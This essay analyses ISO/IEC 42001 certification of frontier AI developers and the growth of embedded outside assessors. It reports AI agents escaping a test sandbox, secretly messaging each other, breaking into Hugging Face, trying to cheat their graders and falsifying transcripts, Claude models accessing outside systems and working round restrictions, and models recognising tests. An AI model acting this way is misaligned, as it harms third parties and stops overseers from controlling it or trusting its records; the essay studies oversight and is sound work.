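Certifiers estimate the length of an audit mainly from the number of people whose work the management system covers. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, gives a table of auditor days that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006.

Suppose a developer has 90 people working full time on its AI systems. Another 30, in departments such as legal and IT, spend half their time on them, which counts as 15 full-time posts. Contractors work 400 hours a week, which counts as 10 posts at 40 hours each. The total is 115. For 86 to 125 people, Sensiba's table lists 12 auditor days for a company that only produces AI systems and 16 for one with several roles. This developer both builds its models and sells access to them, so its audit takes 16 auditor days, or eight working days for two auditors.

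*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions. If the developer has also adopted all 38 controls, the auditors have 197 items to check in 16 days, which allows about 39 minutes for each item in an eight-hour day. One of those items is how the company tests its models, which could easily take a specialist weeks to examine.

Audit time also grows much more slowly than the company. A ten-person firm with several roles gets 6.5 auditor days, and a 175-person one gets 17.5, only 2.7 times as many. This is reasonable if the extra people follow the same procedures, because auditors can take a sample. But headcount is a poor guide to danger, since a small team can now build something very capable. Certifiers also consider how complex an organisation is, but the starting figure is the same for 100 people who make a greeting-card generator and 100 who make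 a model that can find flaws in banking software.

The first visit usually lasts two days, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* that the certifier LRQA wrote for its clients. The visit includes a discussion of strategy with top management and an introduction to the company's AI systems and their impact.

### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 covering four services: Q Business, Textract, Transcribe and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings.

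Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier AI labs to obtain the certificate (Anthropic, 2025). In March, Bell (2025) announced one for Microsoft's office assistant in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. IBM has one for Granite, its family of open models, according to *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist). OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page displays an ISO 42001 badge.

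| Company | What is covered, in the company's words | Certifier | Certifier's accreditation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "our AI management system" | Schellman | ANAB |
| Microsoft | "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat" | Mastermind | International Accreditation Service |
| IBM | "IBM Granite language models" | Schellman | ANAB |
| OpenAI | "consumer and business AI products and models" | Not named | Not named |

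These phrases come from web pages and announcements, and a certificate's scope statement can be narrower or more precise. Microsoft gives customers its certificate and audit report through a portal, and Anthropic provides its certificate through its Trust Center. Public listings give less detail. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certification but no scope statement. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products fall under several security and privacy standards but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

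Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists only the two Copilot products as services in scope, so a customer using another Microsoft AI service can conclude nothing from it. A business that wants a certificate for its own use of Copilot can rely on Microsoft's for part of the evidence, but must hire an assessor to examine its own controls. OpenAI's description of its scope is much broader and covers the company as both producer and provider, although it is unclear whether "models" includes those that OpenAI has not released.

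Companies tend to announce these certificates as if their products had passed a test. Bell wrote that the two Copilot products had "successfully attained" certification, and an IBM vice president called Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". Both announcements also describe the management system, so they are not exactly misleading, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily think that an auditor had tested the model. ISO/IEC 42006 now requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

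Gauthier and Leist report that the whole process took IBM less than three months and ended with no nonconformities, which they present as a sign of mature governance. They may well be right, since IBM had plenty of experience of audits and had worked with Schellman on other certificates. But a lenient audit would also have ended with no nonconformities. Without a second inspection like those that state agencies gave accredited hospitals, an outsider cannot tell whether a clean report reflects a well-run company or a lenient auditor.

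Relatively few organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of around 350 worldwide by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official count. The figure is rough because nobody has published the method behind it. BSI (2026) also wrote in April that only a small number of organisations had completed the process. For comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) draws on ISO's own survey, which found about 97,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 1.47 million for ISO 9001.

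### What a certified company has to do

The most useful requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 may be that a company draw up what amounts to an inventory of its AI systems, along with the data, tools and people behind each one. A company cannot assess the risks of a system that nobody in charge knows about. In a large organisation, where any department can subscribe to an AI service, the inventory may include systems that managers were unaware of.

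The company also has to decide who is responsible for what. If a model causes harm, a document should show who approved its release and what that person knew about the remaining risk. Managers who have to sign such a decision may take more care over it. Staff need a way to raise concerns. When the company finds a fault, it must fix it and look for the cause, knowing that an auditor will return within about a year.

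ISO/IEC 42001 is still too new for the long-term comparisons that researchers made of sites certified to older standards. They linked some of those older certificates to fewer violations and injuries, so an AI certificate probably has at least some effect on comparable everyday faults, such as missing logs, outdated documentation or unanswered complaints.

A company could, however, pass nearly every item in an audit while doing most of them only moderately well. Surve and colleagues illustrate this with an invented operator of self-driving vehicles. They scored each audit answer for conformity and separately for quality, for instance whether staff used a procedure consistently, monitored it and improved it. The operator conformed on 89.9% of the answers. Of those, 34.3% met the researchers' definition of high assurance, or between 22.4% and 46.2% under other definitions. Surve and colleagues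 made up the data and chose the thresholds, so the percentages don't measure how real companies perform.

They also applied their method to a real accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. The car had lost track of where the person was, its software selected the wrong response, and the remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre finished. Investigators also criticised how Cruise reported the incident.

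ISO/IEC 42001 did not yet exist. If Cruise had been audited against it, clause 6 would have required the company to assess the risks of its cars, and a manager to accept whatever risk remained in pulling over after a collision. This would have helped the pedestrian only if someone at Cruise had already considered that a person might be lying under the car.

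## ISO/IEC 42001 measured against frontier risk, 2025–2026

A developer that wants to know whether its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon has to test the model for that ability, preferably before anyone else can use it, because accident records cannot answer the question. An auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001 can ask whether the company has done this testing, but the standard's requirements determine how far the auditor can insist on it.

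### Requirement by requirement

The developer needs to set in advance the level of capability at which a model requires extra precautions. Otherwise managers can see an alarming result and then decide that it is tolerable. The developer needs to test for dangerous abilities and also test its safeguards, because a filter that stops a plain request may let through the same request in disguise. It also needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without those safeguards. All of these measures have to cover internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, which may begin well before a release. Someone must also have the power to delay a release when the results are bad.

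In the table, "permits" means that a general requirement could cover the subject, but the company decides whether to include it. "Silent" means that no clause or listed control deals with the subject specifically.

| Needed to detect frontier risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company must do | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | Permits | Set criteria for acceptable risk | Any limit on what a model can do |
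| Tests for dangerous abilities | Permits | Assess its risks, and normally document how it tests its systems | Tests for help with weapons, hacking or loss of control |
| Tests of safeguards | Demands in part | Check that the measures in its risk plan work | Attempts by skilled attackers to defeat them |
| Protection of model weights | Silent | Treat whatever security risks it has identified | Any particular level of protection |
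| Coverage of internal deployment | Permits | Define what its management system covers | Models that it uses only internally |
| Power to delay a release | Demands in part | Normally, meet its own requirements before deployment | Any rule that a bad result stops a release |

The two partial demands are useful because an auditor can record a nonconformity if a company's plan relies on an untested filter or if the company skips its own conditions for a release. But the certifier cannot delay a release. It can only withhold, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and by then the model may have been on sale for months.

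Companies usually handle security under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27001. OpenAI says its certificate covers the systems that support its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. That is useful to customers worried about their data. The description doesn't mention model weights, though some of the same protections may well cover them.

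The option to leave out internal models is probably the most serious gap. AI companies use models such as GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Rules that apply only from public release therefore miss the period when a model may already be writing code for its successor.

### Writing a safety framework into the management system

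The table understates what a willing developer can do with the standard. Several AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a document stating which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. By itself, a framework is a promise, and outsiders must rely on the company to tell them whether it has kept that promise.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer with the 1% limit, writes its framework into its certified management system. The framework's capability limits become the system's risk criteria. The dangerous-capability tests go under the control on testing, and the safeguards go into the risk treatment plan. The framework also names a safety manager who must approve each release, and that approval becomes a condition for deployment. Every year after that, an outside auditor with access to internal records checks whether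 Alder did what it said it would do.

This could catch real failures. A team working to a deadline might run half the tests, or a manager might raise a limit because the model exceeded it. Alder has to control its documents, so the auditor could see both versions and ask who approved the change. The factory studies support the idea too, since Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises when someone watched them closely. An auditor could check any of the six items in the table if the developer has put it in writing.

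The method depends, however, on the developer's own tests. Suppose Alder's framework calls for extra safeguards if a model correctly answers more than 60% of 200 hard questions about handling dangerous viruses. Alder's staff ask each question once, the model gets 104 right, or 52%, and they release it without the safeguards. Specialists who spent three weeks on the same model, with search tools and several attempts at each question, might have got 142 right, or 71%. Evaluators use the term elicitation for this effort to find out what a model can do at its best.

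Alder's auditors don't run their own tests, so they never see the 71%. They see a limit, a result below it and a signature, all genuine. A knowledgeable auditor might well ask whether one attempt per question is a fair test. But if Alder's procedure calls for one attempt, the auditor would struggle to name a requirement Alder had broken.

Putting the framework into the system also gives a developer a reason to keep it vague. An auditor can much more easily find that Alder has breached the framework if the text calls for 200 questions and a 60% limit than if it calls for "appropriate evaluations before release."

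Auditors also rely on interviews, assuming that employees understand their own work. The sprayer at the chair factory could explain where the empty solvent drums went. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI now writes at least 75% of new code, according to company statements collected by Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that the model does most of a task and a human supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are approving.

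They propose an oral examination. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, and the people responsible would explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design thoroughly and know its findings well, but they wouldn't be expected to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. This would make a manager's signature mean more, although a team can understand its code and still miss a dangerous ability in the model.

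### How far models move between audits

Yearly audits and a three-year certificate were reasonable for a factory, where most of the machines stay the same over a year.

AI models change faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures this for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It uses a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely software work, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

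The best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend continued, a company certified that month would pass through these stages:

| Time since certification | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 27 hours |
| 1 year (surveillance audit) | 3.3 | about 10 times | about 270 hours, or seven working weeks |
| 2 years (surveillance audit) | 6.7 | about 100 times | about 2,700 hours, or 16 working months |
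| 3 years (certificate expires) | 10 | about 1,000 times | about 27,600 hours, or 14 working years |

The last row is a calculation, not a forecast. In a January note, one of METR's researchers calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" (METR, 2026). METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length involve other people, so it isn't clear what a model with a three-year horizon could do. Single measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer work than in software.

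The speed of the trend is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the horizons would grow 8-fold or 13-fold a year, respectively.

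A larger doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

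Even a much slower trend would be a problem for auditors. In January, METR's researcher still gave the long-run doubling time as six to seven months. If the horizon doubles every 6.5 months, it grows by a factor of 3.6 between yearly audits and by a factor of about 46 over the life of a certificate.

An assessment of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's, even though a horizon ten times longer does not make a model ten times more dangerous, and a particular dangerous ability might appear early in the year or not at all. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to repeat its risk assessment when something significant changes, without waiting for the auditor. But if the company fails to do so, the auditor might not find out for a year, or for longer if the next surveillance audit samples a different part of the system.

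### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect their full ability. The models got out onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI describes as a prototype it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

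Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

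Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. They tried to cheat the program that would score them, and looked for clues to how it worked on Hugging Face's servers. They got in using flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login credentials that others had left exposed online. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

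OpenAI had several warnings. Agents began leaving each other notes in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the notes and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the tests, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents began to get out through a different flaw in the same service.

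Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but did not know by whom. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, although Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law required it to. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company by default monitored agents doing internal work on its Codex platform, but not models under evaluation.

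Some of these failures are ordinary management failures. People saw the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance, and the repairs in early July left agents another way out. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. The standard's rule to look for a fault's cause, and for the same fault elsewhere, is sensible for a laboratory whose agents are escaping, provided the management system covers the laboratory.

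### Whether OpenAI's certificate covered the research model

OpenAI's security page listed ISO/IEC 42001 in June 2026, before the break-in, and again in October. The listing covers "consumer and business AI products and models" and describes the company as both a producer and a provider.

The word "producer" suggests that the certificate extends to research. Schellman, a certifier, says the term covers organisations that design, build or train AI products, including those that verify models. Bodkin and colleagues also read OpenAI's and Anthropic's certifications as covering both model development and products.

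The phrase "consumer and business" suggests the opposite, because a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release was neither a consumer nor a business model. GPT-5.6 Sol fits the description better. But a certificate that covers a model does not necessarily cover the separate environment where researchers test it with its safeguards off. OpenAI's public list of audited products, updated a week after the company disclosed the break-in, includes ChatGPT, Codex and other services but no research systems. However, that list covers security and privacy standards, not ISO/IEC 42001.

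The public record therefore does not establish that the certificate covered internal research models. OpenAI's wording makes it slightly more likely that it did not, but only the certificate's scope statement could settle the question. No published evidence shows that certification contributed to the break-in or that an audit should have prevented it. The auditors had no reason to look at the research environment if it was outside the scope. Even if it was inside, a single incident would be little evidence about certification in general, just as one contaminated peanut plant is little evidence about 10,000 food audits.

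A customer who sees the badge on OpenAI's page cannot tell which of these is true. CEPA considers the certificate valuable to nervous corporate customers because it is evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. That may be all they need when buying a chatbot. A government worried about models escaping during tests would first have to ask for the scope statement.

The incident also exposed a problem for auditors who sample records. They normally worry about dishonest managers, but here the system under test was altering the evidence. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, the logs of what they had done, to check that they had solved their tasks in the intended way. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and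 colleagues evaluated contained false entries, in which an agent had run one command and made it look like another. All the falsification they saw was small in scale.

The investigation had limits similar to those of an audit. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The public therefore has mostly OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June, the period an auditor of its management system would most want to examine.

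### Incidents at Anthropic and in a government laboratory

Anthropic also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access to the real internet.

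Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three of the four cases on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. That set contained the fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious.

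An auditor who had visited in the spring would have found no record of the January incident, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. Sampling the transcripts would hardly have helped. If 40 of the 141,000 transcripts showed a break-in, an auditor who read 100 at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing one. Sampling works for common faults, such as missing training records, but very poorly for rare and serious ones.

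Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security, which an audit of procedures might conceivably have found. It also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A management system can require someone to look for such traits, but finding them requires studying the model.

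In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and rated these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

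They were also much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated. But in both companies' accounts, models treated a restriction as an obstacle to get around. Some of Anthropic's October cases also came from everyday internal use, which a certificate may leave out. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports every three to six months and standalone reports, like the October one, in between, so its own accounts appear more often than its certifier has to visit, though outsiders have limited means of checking them.

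The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before their release, also had an incident. During one of its cyber tests, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened.

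Testing for a dangerous ability can create the hazard it is meant to detect, which is a strong reason to include test environments in the scope of a certificate. The hazard also makes it harder for auditors who currently run no tests to start. A certifier would need a secure laboratory to test models for hacking ability, and two AI companies and a government institute all had trouble running such tests safely in 2026.

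### Models that suspect a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

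Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it believes its task is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs, it can misbehave only in the other 40. The expected number of failures in those 40 is 0.8, and there is a 45% chance of seeing none. Now suppose the developer releases the model, people give it a million tasks, and it suspects a test in only 10% of them. It misbehaves 18,000 times, whereas extrapolating from the expected 0.8 failures per 1,000 test runs would have predicted 800.

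The 2% and 10% figures are invented, and the 96% does not show that suspicion of being tested improved Mythos 5.2's behavior. A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have otherwise. A developer could check by comparing runs with and without suspicion, but because only 4% of runs are without it, a useful comparison would need a great many runs. The count would also miss any suspicion that the model never put into words.

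Hospitals have a mild version of this problem, because their improvement faded once the surveyors left. A model does not tire, so if it can recognise tests, it can behave well in every one for as long as it is in use. A certificate that relies on the developer's test records would then overstate how well the model behaves outside tests, even if the auditors read every record and all of them are accurate.

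A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and broke the rules to get a better score. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that its targets were simulated. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would refuse to do to a real company. Test results could therefore make a suspicious model look better or worse than it is, and auditors have no simple way to correct for this.

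ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a developer to report how often its models treat an interaction as a possible test. An auditor could ask about this under the general requirement to use suitable test methods, but would depend on the developer for the answer.

The alternative is to monitor models while they work, usually by having another AI review their actions and written reasoning. This is less artificial than testing, and a developer can list it as a safeguard in its management system. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers expected. An auditor who confirms in January that a monitor is running and catches bad behaviour would have to repeat the check on each new model, but the next scheduled visit may be eleven months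 away.

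## Outside assessors gain access to AI developers, 2025–2026

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let small outside teams into their offices, on terms very different from those of a certification audit. An assessor who works inside a company for months can check a new model without waiting for the next scheduled audit.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, among other abilities. These testers tried out the model itself, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require auditors to do. But outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem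 arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work itself. Still, a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the break-in, so a test scheduled around a release would have missed it.

A few months before the break-in, METR had tried assessing whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to models and information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without people's knowledge or permission. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

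### Four levels of assurance

An "independent assessment" can involve anything from three weeks of access to a chatbot to three years of access to the company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. They range from the lowest level, where auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

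| Level | Length | Main access | Should detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
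| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, internal messages about safety, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

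Alder, the invented developer, shows what the extra money might buy. Its staff got the model to score 52% on a virus test, when specialists could have got 71%. An AAL-1 team would run its own tests, but might not have the time or skill to get the higher score. AAL-2 auditors would repeat some of Alder's tests, look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and try much harder to draw out its abilities. They would have a reasonable chance of finding the 71%, but would still miss a second model that Alder was training in secret.

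AAL-2 auditors would also check that the model they examined was the one customers were using. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. By contrast, a management system certificate stays valid when the company replaces its models.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable and AAL-2 as likely to become so by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

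The authors used their own judgement to decide what each level should detect. The paper has no figures for AI audits comparable to those from the second inspections of hospitals. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, and their employers could benefit if companies have to buy more assessments. Another author works for UL Solutions, the company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory.

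### A checklist for evaluators

Readers of an evaluation also need to know the conditions the evaluators worked under. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a voluntary standard with a checklist on which evaluators show how they met a baseline of independence, access and transparency. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it covers access to the AI system, its data and its documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

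AEF-1 therefore makes an evaluation easier to judge without making it more thorough. Suppose two groups each report finding no dangerous ability in the same model, one after two weeks with the public version and the other after two months with the filters off. If both fill in the checklist honestly, a reader can see why the second group's result is stronger evidence. But an evaluator can meet every access condition for a released model without learning what the company's other models are doing.

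### Testing the staff instead of the model

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits are oral examinations for staff who approve research done by AI. The paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The auditors would first study a piece of work without telling the staff responsible for it. They would then question the staff, soon enough to prevent cramming, for perhaps 90 minutes. No one person would need to know everything, but every important part would need someone in the room who could explain it. Staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. Failing would not lead to disciplinary action, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

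The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass would come with a deadline for filling the gaps. After a fail, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team could show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Staff could appeal to a review board.

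Auditors who select projects at random can find a widespread problem with few examinations. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 examinations have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If staff would fail on only 5%, 17 examinations have about a 58% chance, and auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. They would therefore do better to combine random selection with warning signs, such as large code changes that hardly anyone commented on.

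Like the monthly case reviews that the American College of Surgeons required of hospitals, this makes people account for their work to others who understand it. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it also includes a rule that a bad result stops a release. But adopting the rule and letting the auditors in would be voluntary, so a developer that wanted to keep a release on schedule could decline to do either.

### METR at Anthropic

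In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged, among other things, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

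Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask the examiners to leave.

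METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but they have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two assessments based on extensive private information. Both concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research, which could lead to models that improve their successors faster than people can supervise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

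A certification auditor would have trouble producing that second finding, because the auditor would check only that Anthropic had compared its models with the threshold. METR examined the same question as Anthropic and reached a different answer, and Anthropic could not stop it from saying so.

In the other assessment, Anthropic had no veto but still removed much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly because the report concerns the dangers of rapid AI development. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders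 cannot tell which motive lay behind a given cut.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether that material mattered. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much was withheld, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it contains. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have read it differently.

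### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI chose four organisations and agreed a separate scope with each.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards |
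| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Besides running tests, the team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining controls and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. Both questions concern the period before a release, which ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out of its certificate.

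Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish those requests and any refusals. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 checklist.

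OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found another break-in like the one by an unreleased prototype, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but not the public. This is the most serious restriction in the agreement, because the public already knows far more about released models.

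Apollo's terms are different. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers may therefore learn little from an employee's account of a problem that left no documents, although the account could show Apollo's team where to look.

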